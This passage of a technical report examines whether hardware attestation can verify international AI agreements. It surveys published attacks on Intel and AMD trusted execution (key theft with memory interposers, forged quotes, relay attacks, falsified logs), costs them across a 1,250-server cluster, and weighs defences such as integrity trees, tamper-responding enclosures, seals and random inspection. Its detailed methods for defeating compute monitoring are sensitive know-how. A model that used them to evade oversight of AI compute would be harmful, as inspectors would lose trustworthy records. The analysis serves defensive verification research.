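Researchers have already used stolen keys to deceive working systems, mostly blockchain networks, which often let a stranger's computer join if it can attest that it runs an approved enclave.

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team forged quotes with its own version of Intel's Quoting Enclave. With these quotes, the team obtained the keys that protect data on two networks, Phala and Secret, and could decrypt that data across each network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that the team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received its "consensus seed", a secret the network gives only to trusted members.

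The forgery against Crust, a storage network, is closer to the treaty case. A member of Crust has to prove that it is storing the files it claims to, and the researchers showed that an attacker with the stolen key and a modified enclave can fake those proofs. The attacks on Phala and Secret each exposed a secret once, whereas Crust would keep accepting false statements about what a machine was doing.

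The later TEE.fail attack did the same to systems that rely on TDX. In a conference poster, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe BuilderNet, which assembles transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Its users rely on TDX to stop operators from reading their orders. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. At the time, BuilderNet accepted only operators in approved clouds, which kept out a hobbyist with an interposer but not the owner of an approved cloud.

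Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary software inside TDX, to pass off another computer's Nvidia report as their own. Combining a forged TDX quote with a genuine Nvidia report worked against both the language-model application and a tool that hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that contain runnable code.

A fabricated record could name real GPUs that were somewhere else. If a GPU's report identifies the chip, an inspectorate with a list of the GPUs would notice if one GPU had produced the reports for a hundred. It still couldn't tell from the report which computer the GPU was in, or what that computer was doing.

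Intel has since revoked the key that a public bot used to sign forged quotes for TEE.fail. A verifier that downloaded the new revocation list after 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public, should reject the bot's quotes. But Intel could revoke that key because somebody was using it in public. Intel invites reports of other keys in malicious use, but a state that signs only plausible records would give nobody a reason to report its key.

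These forgeries were all about what a machine was at one moment or whether it held some files. None of the researchers had to invent months of entries that agreed across a thousand servers.

### When a genuine machine answers for a different one

In 2026 researchers described how an attacker can pass attestation without a stolen attestation key by exploiting the connection between the verifier and the server.

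TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client knows its encrypted connection ends inside a protected machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they come from different endpoints.

In the simplest version, the inspectorate connects to what it believes is server 17 and sends a random number. A doctored machine answers, opens its own connection to a genuine server and passes the number on. The genuine server puts the number in a report, signs it and sends it back, and the doctored machine forwards it to the inspectorate. The inspectorate finds nothing wrong with the report, and then receives the log entries over its connection to the doctored machine.

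This is a relay attack. In a related diversion attack, two machines run identical approved software, and the attacker redirects the client's connection from the intended machine to the other. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's protocol and on a draft internet standard.

To prevent a relay, the report has to contain something tied to this connection's keys. In TLS, the two sides first agree on a shared secret, then derive keys for the rest of the opening exchange (the handshake), and finally derive keys for the data. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake, using ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. Four tied the report to none of these keys and three only to the shared secret, so all seven allowed relays. Sardar's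 own proposal tied the report to the handshake keys but not to the data keys.

The affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The people who wrote the draft standard withdrew it in July 2026. Sardar believes that attesting after the handshake, once the data keys exist, can close the gap.

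Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, sees less danger in the better designs, where the report also covers the server's certificate. A relay then succeeds only if the matching private key leaks, which Sakurai assumes takes a physical attack. Sardar replies in effect that the flaw matters even without physical access. The disagreement matters less for an inspectorate, because the host has physical access.

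A list of chip numbers would limit relays, since the inspectorate could reject a report from any processor other than server 17's own. The host would then have to keep that processor running the approved program. But the host might connect the GPUs to a second, unlisted processor, unless the logging program checked which GPUs it controlled.

### What 1,250 servers would cost

If the inspectorate accepted any genuine chip, the host could use one stolen key to sign for the whole data centre. If it accepts only listed chips, the host needs a key for each one, because the manufacturer's certificate ties even a stolen key to its own chip, as Sakurai notes.

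Consider a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers of eight. The cost of attacking all of them is roughly

C = R + b·E + N·(P + t·(L + V))

R is the cost of research, b is the number of workbenches, and E is the cost of equipment for each one. N is the number of servers, and P is the price of any parts that stay inside each server. Each server is out of service for t hours, and every hour costs L in labour and V in lost computing.

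WireTap took 45 minutes to extract a key. At that rate, 1,250 servers would take 937.5 hours, or 39 days on one bench working day and night, and just under four days on ten benches. This is only an illustration, because WireTap attacked DDR4 memory and current servers use DDR5. Goodin gives a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail, which works on DDR5. Neither figure is likely to include the time needed to take a server out of its rack and put it back.

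| Time per server | One bench, day and night | Ten benches |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes | 2.6 days | 6 hours |
| 45 minutes | 39 days | 3.9 days |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 143 days | 14 days |
| 8 hours | 417 days | 42 days |

The third row adds two hours of handling to WireTap's time and is probably the most realistic of the four. The host could also spread the 1,250 visits over a year, at three or four a day, and record them as repairs.

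The cost estimates assume two technicians at $100 an hour each, GPUs that would otherwise earn $3 an hour, and 20 specialists at $300,000 a year who spend one year adapting the published attack to the host's servers. The table compares stealing keys at ten benches, which takes 2 hours 45 minutes per server, with leaving a DDRop board in every server, which takes one hour per server.

| Cost | Stealing every key | A board in every server |
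|---|---:|---:|
| Research | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Equipment and parts | $10,000 | $199,000 |
| Labour | $688,000 | $250,000 |
| Lost computing | $83,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $6.8 million | $6.5 million |

A large order of boards would presumably cost less than the $159 each that De Meulemeester and colleagues report, but the table doesn't include the work of assembling 1,250 of them. Its figures also hold only if one board per server is enough.

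At an assumed $400,000 per server, the cluster would cost $500 million, so either attack would raise the cost by about 1.3% to 1.4%. The true price in 2026 depends on the GPUs and the network, but a different price wouldn't change the conclusion much. For a $159 board to be 1% of a server's price, the server would have to cost $15,900, and eight current AI processors cost far more than that.

Changing the time per server makes little difference. At eight hours each, stealing the keys would cost $8.3 million in total instead of $6.8 million. The cost of research matters much more. If research cost $60 million, the total would be about 12% of the cluster's price. If it cost $1 billion, the ceiling in RAND's highest category, the total would be twice the cluster's price, and a state would then want to use the method on many clusters. For hardware with no published attack, such as the signing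 key in AMD's newest servers, nobody outside the agencies knows what R is.

An inventory of chips therefore adds less than it seems to. Stealing 1,250 keys instead of one costs this host about $770,000 more in labour and lost computing. Secrecy may be the larger burden, because the work now takes a team of technicians, and each visit leaves evidence that an inspector could find or a defector could reveal.

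### The attacks compared

The next table lists the main published attacks from the earlier sections. The costs cover equipment, not research, except for Tarnovsky's, which is a commercial price for the work. The times are for one machine after preparation. Updates have since blocked several of the software attacks, including Foreshadow, SGAxe and Fabricked.

| Attack | Target | Access | Cost | Time | Result |
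|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | Intel's built-in TPM | Software | None | Under 2 minutes | Private key |
| EUCLEAK | Infineon security chips | Probe above the chip | About €10,000 | Minutes, then 24 hours of computing | Keys from a login token and a smartcard |
| Tarnovsky's needle | Infineon security chip | Opened chip | About $200,000 | 6 to 7 hours | Access to every key, by his account |
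| faulTPM | AMD's built-in TPM, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Opened case | Under $200 | 2 to 3 hours | The TPM's stored secrets |
| Foreshadow, SGAxe | Intel SGX | Software | None | No visit needed | Attestation keys |
| VoltPillager | Intel SGX on Core processors | Opened case | About $30 | About 2 minutes | Keys of test enclaves |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer | Under $1,000 | 45 minutes | Attestation key |
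| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Interposer | Under $1,000 | 3 minutes, in press reports | PCK |
| Voltage glitch | AMD Secure Processor, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Opened case | About $42 | 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | Attestation keys |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | Software and firmware | None | About 21 hours, unattended | Root secret |
| CounterSEVeillance | AMD SEV-SNP guests | Software | None | Under 8 minutes | A guest's own key |
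| *SKYFALL* | AMD SEV-SNP guests | Software | None | No visit needed | Guest registers and a disk key |
| TPM reset | Separate TPM | Opened case | Much less than bus sniffing | About 10 minutes | False measurement |
| TPM Genie | Separate TPM on an I2C bus | Interposer | Low; open-source design | Seconds to fit on a plug-in card | False measurement |
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory modules | About $10 | One brief visit | False measurement |
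| Battering RAM | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Interposer | About $50 | One visit | False measurement |
| DDRop | Intel TDX, DDR5 | Interposer | $159 | Minutes to fit | False measurement |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 5 | Software and firmware | None | No visit needed | False measurement |
| Staleus | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Software | None | No visit needed | False measurement |
| *Mior* | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 5 | Software, firmware and a plug-in device | A graphics card | No visit once the card is in place | False measurement |

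On current Intel servers, the host can either take the key or falsify the measurement. The published attacks on current AMD servers let the host falsify measurements and take keys that belong to the guest.

For the software attacks, t in the cost model no longer includes a technician's time. BadFuse takes about 21 hours per server, but a script can run it on all 1,250 at once. At $24 an hour for each eight-GPU server, the lost computing time would be worth about $630,000. The host could avoid most of that loss by running the attack while the servers were idle.

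Official severity ratings are a poor guide to this choice. Sardar lists the relay flaw at 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked at 5.9, while WireTap and TEE.fail, which took keys from Intel's server processors, have no rating.

### Logs that erase their own keys

Some logs limit the damage from a stolen key by changing the key after every entry. The logging program starts with a secret, K1, which the inspectorate also knows. It uses K1 to compute an authentication code for the first entry, hashes K1 to get K2, and erases K1. It then does the same for the second entry with K2, and so on. The inspectorate can repeat the hashes from K1 and check every code.

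If the host breaks into the server after entry 99 and steals K100, it can forge entry 100 and everything after it. It can't calculate K99, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash, so it can't replace any earlier entry. A variant uses signatures, so the inspectorate doesn't have to keep a secret. It creates a new key pair for each period and erases the old private key.

This works only if the program erased the old keys. The inspectorate can't observe the erasure from abroad, and a doctored program could send every key to the host before deleting it. If the host obtained K1 on the first day, it could derive all the later keys and rewrite the log from the beginning.

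Even the approved program might fail to erase a key on current servers. It erases K99 by overwriting it, but a DDRop board drops selected writes, so the old key could presumably stay in memory. The host might also copy the encrypted key beforehand and restore it later, since the memory has no freshness check. No published work demonstrates either attack against a key-erasing log, and the host would still need a way to read or use the key.

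The protection therefore depends on when the host decides to cheat. Suppose a government keeps to the agreement in March and decides in June to hide a training run from March. A key stolen in June won't help. But if it planned the run in January and prepared the servers first, it already controlled the March entries when the program wrote them.

### Answers given live and entries already sent

If the agreement required only that the host deliver a signed log at the end of the year, the host could wait until December, see what foreign intelligence and the press had found out, and write a log that accounted for those findings. With the keys, it could put any dates it liked on the entries.

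Random numbers make this harder if each quote must also contain the latest value of the log's chain. In the toy log, the inspectorate sends 5831 after the second job. The host has to answer with either 360, which commits it to the true entry, or 760, which commits it to the false one. The host must have signed the quote after the inspectorate chose the number and before the answer arrived, so the inspectorate learns when the host signed that version of the log without relying on the host's clock.

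A host with a stolen key can keep it on a laptop and sign a response within a fraction of a second, so random numbers don't reveal the forgery. But they force the host to decide what to report before it knows what the inspectorate will discover. If the host reports 40 GPU-hours in March and a former employee describes the full 640 in May, the host can no longer change its March entry.

The host can gain some time by claiming that the network is down. It then has to include the outage in its false history, and frequent outages at convenient moments would look suspicious.

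Sending entries abroad has a similar effect. Once the inspectorate holds the latest chain value, a real hash function keeps the host from finding a different history that leads to it. Copies help most when the host can't command the recipients. The host could tell a domestic customer to replace its receipt for 640 GPU-hours, but a foreign customer might keep the original.

Imamura proposes attested certificates for finished computations, such as an audit of a program's source code, and argues that they don't need a random number because many verifiers will reuse them. If the manufacturer later revokes the firmware version that signed a certificate, the owner can run the audit again and get a new one. An inspectorate can't replace a log of past work this way, because the events it records can't be repeated.

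If it learns in June that the host had a server's key, it could still rely on entries it received before the theft. But it would need to know when the theft happened, and a forged quote doesn't contain that date.

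## Defences against a host that owns the building

Most of the attacks on current servers would be harder if the processor could check whether its memory was up to date. Intel's first SGX processors could do this without relying on the owner's honesty. Other defences rely on a third party to report a theft, guard a building or detect an attack by the host as it happens, and these work less well when the host is the attacker.

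### Version numbers that the host can't roll back

*MGX* (2020) explains that the early SGX processors kept a version number for every 64 bytes of protected memory, raised it at each write and mixed it into their encryption. This defeats the codebook that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on.

The version numbers don't fit on the chip, so the processor stores them in ordinary memory, where a host could restore an old number along with the old data. To prevent this, the processor arranges them in a tree. It computes a check value for each group of numbers from those numbers and a counter one level up, according to *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020). That counter belongs to a group with its own check value, and so on up to a top level inside the processor.

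Suppose a logging program raises its entry number from 4,117 to 4,118. In a small tree, the write changes these values:

| Value | Where it is | Before the write | After the write |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Entry number | Memory, encrypted | 4,117 | 4,118 |
| Version of that line | Memory | 6 | 7 |
| Counter one level up | Memory | 11 | 12 |
| Top counter | Processor | 20 | 21 |

The host writes back the old entry number, version 6 and their old check values. The processor recomputes the group's check value with the counter above it, now 12, and finds a mismatch because it made the old value with 11. If the host also restores the 11, the mismatch moves up a level, where the processor made the old check value with 20 but now uses 21. The host can't restore the 20 because that counter never leaves the chip. Dropping a write fails for the same reason.

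A tree would therefore stop BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. It probably wouldn't stop CacheWarp or Fabricked, which drop a write before it reaches the memory controller, so the counters don't increase. The old design also failed to protect its keys from Foreshadow, which read them inside the processor.

### What a tree costs

Version numbers are 56 bits each and add 11% to storage and memory traffic, according to *MGX*. For a terabyte of memory, the version numbers alone would take up about 110 gigabytes. A deeper tree also takes longer to check, and *SecScale* says this is why Intel limited protected memory on PCs to 128 or 256 megabytes. Intel could have kept more of the top-level counters on the chip, but Johnson and colleagues point out that protected memory would then grow only in proportion to the on-chip storage.

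*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to protect the connection between processor and memory without a tree. Its fastest version ran 18.8% faster on average than a design with a tree, and 37.7% faster on programs that use memory heavily. Compared with SecDDR, the tree therefore slowed programs by about 16% on average, and by about 27% when they used memory heavily. SecDDR itself slowed programs by less than 1%.

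Intel already protects another connection in this way. Johnson and colleagues write that in servers with two processors, the link between them encrypts SGX data, detects changes and blocks replays. A link is easier to protect than memory because the receiver uses each message at once, so a running count at each end is enough, whereas memory may have to return a line weeks after the processor wrote it. Protecting the memory connection like a link would defeat an interposer, but the memory module would need its own security circuitry, which a host could attack.

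An agreement on AI might not need freshness for a whole terabyte of memory. Adding two levels to Intel's tree would increase the memory it covers from 128 megabytes to 8 gigabytes. That is enough for a logging program and the 4-gigabyte table in which AMD records who owns each page of a terabyte. Such a partial tree would still require a new processor, and the manufacturers seem to be pursuing other designs.

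Intel's cryptographic integrity mode doesn't restore freshness. It computes a 28-bit check value from the ciphertext, the address and a key, without a version number, so an old line passes the check if the host also restores its old check value. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its next server processors and concentrate on TDX. The planned additions include protected connections to devices and quantum-resistant cryptography. Neither would let a processor check whether its memory is current, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

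Dropping SGX could still help an inspectorate because Intel will have to move the keys that authenticate TDX quotes out of SGX enclaves, where TEE.fail found the PCK. If Intel, like AMD, keeps them in a part of the chip that never writes them to memory, an interposer can't read them. However, a host could still use DDRop to falsify the measurement. Intel will also support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

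### Revocation needs someone to report the theft

Firmware updates work reasonably well against a hostile owner as long as the keys are safe, because verifiers can use attestation to check which machines have the updates. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this procedure TCB Recovery.

If a key is stolen, the manufacturer should revoke it by adding its certificate to a signed list of those that verifiers should no longer accept. Each verifier downloads this list. Revocation takes effect within days once the manufacturer knows which key to list.

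Manufacturers often learn of an attack when a researcher announces it publicly. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced online that a key had been extracted from an Intel Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) responded eight days later that the work seemed to extend earlier research, and that the researcher had tested machines without the latest fixes or the recommended write protection. Researchers gain a reputation by announcing such results, but a state that did so would lose the use of the key.

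A key theft can also be discovered because two parties use the same key. Suppose a criminal steals the key of an honest company's server. If the server signs log entry 4,118 and the criminal signs a different entry 4,118, a verifier who receives both knows that something is wrong. A host that steals its own server's key controls both signers and can ensure that the verifier sees only one version. The inspectorate would have to learn of the theft from a defector, foreign intelligence or an inspection.

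An inspectorate could instead replace keys on a schedule, without waiting for evidence. Intel's multi-processor servers generate their root keys when they are first set up, and Johnson and colleagues describe how an owner can delete those keys, create new ones and register the server again. If the inspectorate required this every month, a stolen key would be useful for a month at most, but the host could steal the new keys too. The last section estimated that one round for 1,250 servers would cost about $770,000 in labour and lost computing. Twelve rounds would cost about $9.3 million a year, less than 2% of the cluster's price. On AMD's servers, replacing the fused root secret would mean replacing the processor.

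With a list of known chips, the host would have to steal a key for every server, but the inspectorate couldn't tell from the list whether the host had done so. The inspectorate could at least remove a suspect chip from the list without asking the manufacturer, which may be in the host's country or the inspectorate's. If it removes chips on suspicion alone, though, an honest host may lose the use of working servers.

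### Proof that a server is in a trusted data centre

Several designs are meant to prove that a server is guarded, since guards can keep an outsider with an interposer away from it.

In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a data centre reads each processor's permanent number from data signed by the manufacturer, then signs and publishes a certificate for that number. A verifier checks the quote as usual and compares the number in it with the number in the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai uses the processor's number because, unlike attestation keys, it stays the same through firmware updates.

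*Proof of Cloud* compares a TDX quote with one from a TPM and relies on the cloud provider's certificate for that TPM to show where the server is. Sakurai says a quote from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds and objects that the design inherits the TPM's weaknesses.

Both designs work against a rogue customer. Suppose a company promises its users that it processes their data on a well-known cloud, but actually uses a server in its own workshop and has stolen the key from that server's processor. The workshop's processor is number 902 and the cloud's is number 317.

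| | Rogue customer | Host state and its cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Processor whose key the attacker steals | 902, in a workshop | 317, in the cloud company's data centre |
| Number in the manufacturer's certificate | 902 | 317 |
| Number in the cloud company's certificate | 317 | 317 |
| Result of the check | Rejected | Accepted |

The certificates in the second column are correct. Processor 317 is in the data centre, and the technicians who took its key work there.

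*Proof of Cloud* explicitly treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that the provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue from an attack than it could gain. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. These assumptions are sensible for a company that sells to banks, but they fail when a ministry orders the company to cooperate, pays its costs and forbids it to tell anyone, because customers who never hear of the attack can't respond by switching providers. The company could even certify a processor that is in a government laboratory.

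Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs an endorsement of it. In an inspection the owner is the host, so the inspectorate would be relying on an endorsement from the party it is inspecting.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, comes closer to what an inspectorate needs. Sakurai describes a shared registry of processors and their locations, run by several independent organisations. Registration requires demanding checks, such as members inspecting the machine in person and attaching radio tags that show tampering, and a majority must approve each entry. Witnesses from outside the host's country would make entries more credible, but they could only confirm where the processor was on the day of their visit, and the host would still own the building after they left. Location certificates would be more trustworthy if the servers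 were in a neutral country with guards whom neither side controlled, though few states would want to keep their largest AI clusters there.

### Boxes that erase their keys

Banks have long used hardware security modules, which are small computers in sealed boxes that store keys and sign or encrypt data with them. Their designers assume that whoever holds a module may be a thief. The better modules are tamper-responding, which means they erase their keys if somebody tries to get in.

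The usual sensor is a mesh of fine conductors wrapped around the circuit board. A monitoring circuit measures its electrical properties, such as resistance and capacitance. When a drill or needle changes them, the circuit erases the memory that holds the keys. At level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such devices, the enclosure has to detect penetration from any direction and erase unprotected secrets at once. It also has to protect them against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

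A mesh without power detects nothing, so these boxes contain a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses an alternative that derives the key from the enclosure. No two meshes are quite alike, so the device can measure its mesh at startup and compute a key from the readings. If the readings are 31, 58 and 12, the key might be a hash of those numbers. If someone drills a hole that changes the 58 to 61, even with the power off, the device computes a different key, which can't decrypt anything. A practical design also has to tolerate the small changes that heat and age cause in the readings. Once the device is running, the same circuit monitors the mesh for intrusion and can delete the key.

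Some of the best-known attacks avoided the mesh by exploiting weak software inside it or wiring left outside it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758, a module whose hardware had reached level 4 of an earlier version of the standard. They did this without opening the module, by exploiting a weakness in the commands that its banking software accepted. They needed about 20 minutes of access, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson tapped the card data in a certified payment terminal by pushing a bent paperclip through a gap to reach an unprotected wire.

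If an agreement put only the signing key in a secure box and left the AI server outside, the host could send the box false reports over its cable, just as it can with a separate TPM, and the box would sign them. The box therefore has to contain everything whose behaviour the signature describes, including the processor, its memory and the wires between them.

### Enclosing a whole server

O'Gara and colleagues suggest adapting such enclosures to servers or entire racks. With a working enclosure, a technician couldn't attach an interposer, tamper with the supply voltage or reset a TPM without setting off the alarm. Software attacks such as Staleus would still work, as would a false certificate from the manufacturer.

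Heat is the most obvious difficulty. Much of the existing protection was designed for smartcards and other low-power chips, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. Eight GPUs at 700 watts each produce 5.6 kilowatts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. For large spaces, O'Gara and colleagues mention a sensor that sends radio waves through the enclosure and measures the reflections, which change if somebody inserts a tool. Server fans and moving coolant would presumably change the reflections too.

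Repairs are another problem, because somebody has to open the enclosure to replace failed memory modules and power supplies. If the host's technicians can do this alone, the enclosure no longer protects against the host, but requiring an inspector to be present may put an expensive server out of use for days.

False alarms could be the largest cost. Even if each enclosure erased its keys by mistake only once in ten years, a cluster of 1,250 servers would have 125 false alarms a year, or about one every three days. Each would require a visit to inspect the server and load new keys. Some proposed responses go further and destroy the chip. At the $400,000 per server assumed earlier, destroying the contents of 125 servers a year would cost $50 million, a tenth of the price of the cluster.

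False alarms would also help a host hide failed attacks. An attacker who is learning to get through a mesh will set it off many times, and each failure looks like a malfunction. If 125 alarms a year are normal, chance alone will change the number by about 11 from year to year, so ten failed attacks could easily pass unnoticed. The inspectorate could examine every box that erased itself, which would reveal a drilled hole but might miss a subtler attempt. It should also restrict the supply of enclosures. Tarnovsky could practise on TPM chips that cost pennies, but a host that received 1,250 numbered boxes would have to account for each one.

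In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research, and they want outside teams to try to break the enclosures. For existing servers, an enclosure is the most promising protection against interposers because it needs no new processor. But its price and its resistance to attack by a state are unknown. Evidence from the security modules banks use doesn't settle either question, because those modules are much smaller than servers, run cooler and are easier to replace.

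### Seals, images and random checks

An inspector who visits the data centre can look for the attack directly. The simplest aid is a tamper-evident seal, which should show if somebody has opened a server but doesn't prevent it. Seals are cheap, but Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds and typically defeated them in minutes with simple tools. An inspector can make forgery harder by using seals with random patterns, such as glitter in clear resin, and comparing each one with an earlier photograph.

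Photographs and X-rays can also reveal changes to the hardware. A board inserted between a memory module and its slot should stand out when compared with a picture of an approved server. A change inside a chip is much harder to find. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, hidden changes become harder for defenders to detect, but also harder for attackers to make. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its design files is another open problem.

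No inspectorate could examine every server closely, so it would choose some at random. Let N be the number of servers, m the number that the host has altered, and d the chance that an inspector who examines an altered server notices. If the inspector makes k checks and might pick the same server twice, the chance of finding at least one alteration is

P = 1 − (1 − d·m/N)^k

The fraction m/N is the chance that a check lands on an altered server, and d·m/N is the chance that it also detects the alteration. The part in brackets is the chance that one check finds nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k checks find nothing.

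Suppose inspectors notice one alteration in five, so d is 0.2, and make ten checks. If the host has altered every server, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one alteration, because 1 − 0.8^10 is 0.89. If it has altered a tenth of them, the chance falls to 18%. The next table shows how much the chance rises with more checks or better ones.

| Share of servers altered | 10 checks, d = 0.2 | 149 checks, d = 0.2 | 10 checks, d = 0.9 |
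|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 2% | 26% | 9% |

These odds suit an agreement that is mainly about large training runs. To hide a job that used 1,000 of the 1,250 servers, the host would have to falsify the records of all 1,000. If each server needed a board that stayed in place, ten mediocre checks would have an 83% chance of finding one. The same inspection would be unlikely to catch a host hiding a small project on a dozen servers.

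The formula counts only alterations that are present during the visit, so it misses an interposer that the host removed after stealing a key. If the host has ten workbenches and an inspector arrives while a server is on each, ten random checks would find one of those servers only 7.7% of the time, even if the inspector recognises every alteration he examines (d = 1). If the guards delay the inspector at the gate while technicians put the equipment away, the chance is zero. Once the host has all the keys it needs, m is zero, and better X-rays don't help because there may be no alterations left to find.

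Seals can partly fix this, because a broken seal stays broken after the host removes the interposer. But they work only if the host has no legitimate reason to break them. In the previous section's example, the host disguised its 1,250 key thefts as routine repairs, at a rate of three or four a day. To tell the thefts from real repairs, the inspectorate would need someone in the building to watch each server from when it left the rack until it was resealed.

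## What the attacks imply for verifying agreements on AI

People who design verification for AI agreements mostly accept that a host state might attack its own machines, but they draw different conclusions. Some want hardware that even a state couldn't open, while others would settle for hardware that shows when somebody has opened it. Other proposals avoid trusting the host's chips at all, or treat a signed record as one piece of evidence among several.

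### Hardware meant to withstand a state

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed a device called a FlexHEG, in which a small second processor, the guarantee processor, monitors an AI chip and signs statements about its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor in one sealed enclosure. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the signing key and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

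Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want to avoid relying on the AI chip's reports about itself. In their proposed version for stronger guarantees, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. If the host declares a job of 40 GPU-hours but runs one of 640, the guarantee processor observes the longer job's traffic. Altering the server's software wouldn't help the host, because the guarantee processor doesn't rely on that software.

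Rival states would still have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor and the enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the states design both together and justify every choice, which would make a back door harder to insert. States that can't cooperate so closely could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. For example, it would lock if a hidden flaw made one processor report 40 GPU-hours while the other correctly reported 640. Each state could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since neither would want to supply an enclosure that its rival could open.

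Inspectors from both blocs would watch the factories and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone added 1,000 doctored devices to production, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one. The testers would still have to recognise the flaw, which is difficult if it is a hardware trojan.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, explains why supporters consider secure hardware worthwhile. Purely mathematical proofs of what a computer ran still require far too much computation for AI, and without secure hardware there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring. The low cost of WireTap and DDRop supports the claim that undermining monitoring can be cheap.

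The main objection is that nobody knows whether the enclosure would work. Petrie and Aarne themselves write that states can probably get into the best ones available today, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. If defeating the first enclosure cost a state $1 billion but each one after that cost only $500, the rest would offer little protection. Four products held the highest FIPS rating when Petrie and Aarne wrote. No one had publicly broken any of them, but their makers reveal so little about the defences that this is little evidence of whether a state could break them.

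The enclosure also has to stay shut when hardware inside it fails. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so a sealed unit could keep working after a few failures.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet built a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into AI chips would need one to four years of design work, and that frontier AI developers would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using older chips. The built-in version therefore cannot meet their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. A version that replaces a server's network card could be ready sooner, but it might be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip.

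### Settling for traces

If no hardware can keep a state out, it might be enough that the state can't get in unnoticed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended tamper-evident chips as an intermediate step. It distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and judged that such chips could be sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. The report, published 21 months before the TEE.fail attack, estimated that leading firms could develop adequate protection in 18 months to four years.

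Ansari considers it economically implausible for a hostile state to edit or probe thousands of chips in a laboratory, and regards a compromised supply chain as the more serious danger. The hardware then only has to ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with surveillance and accounting of nuclear material.

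The argument about scale doesn't hold for the recent attacks on memory. WireTap and TEE.fail don't require opening the chip, and the earlier estimate put the cost of stealing 1,250 keys at about 1.4% of the cluster's price. The comparison with nuclear inspection also has a problem. An inspector can detect the diversion of plutonium by measuring what remains in the store, but copying a signing key leaves the original in place, so current servers aren't tamper-evident against this kind of theft.

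A seal or an enclosure around the server could supply the missing evidence, but only if inspectors fit it before the host steals the server's key. If a server arrives in January, the host takes the key in February and the inspectors seal the server in March, the seal will be intact at every later visit even though the host can forge quotes. The inspectors would have to follow each server from the factory or, after sealing it, have it create new keys, which AMD's servers can't do. A seal also wouldn't reveal a software attack.

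Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an expert can defeat some older seals, but expect that doing so undetected across a large part of a data centre would be difficult. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If a technician spoiled one seal in a hundred, stealing 1,250 keys would leave about a dozen damaged seals for the host to explain. The host could attribute them to ordinary wear if honest repairs damaged just as many.

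### Devices that only one side trusts

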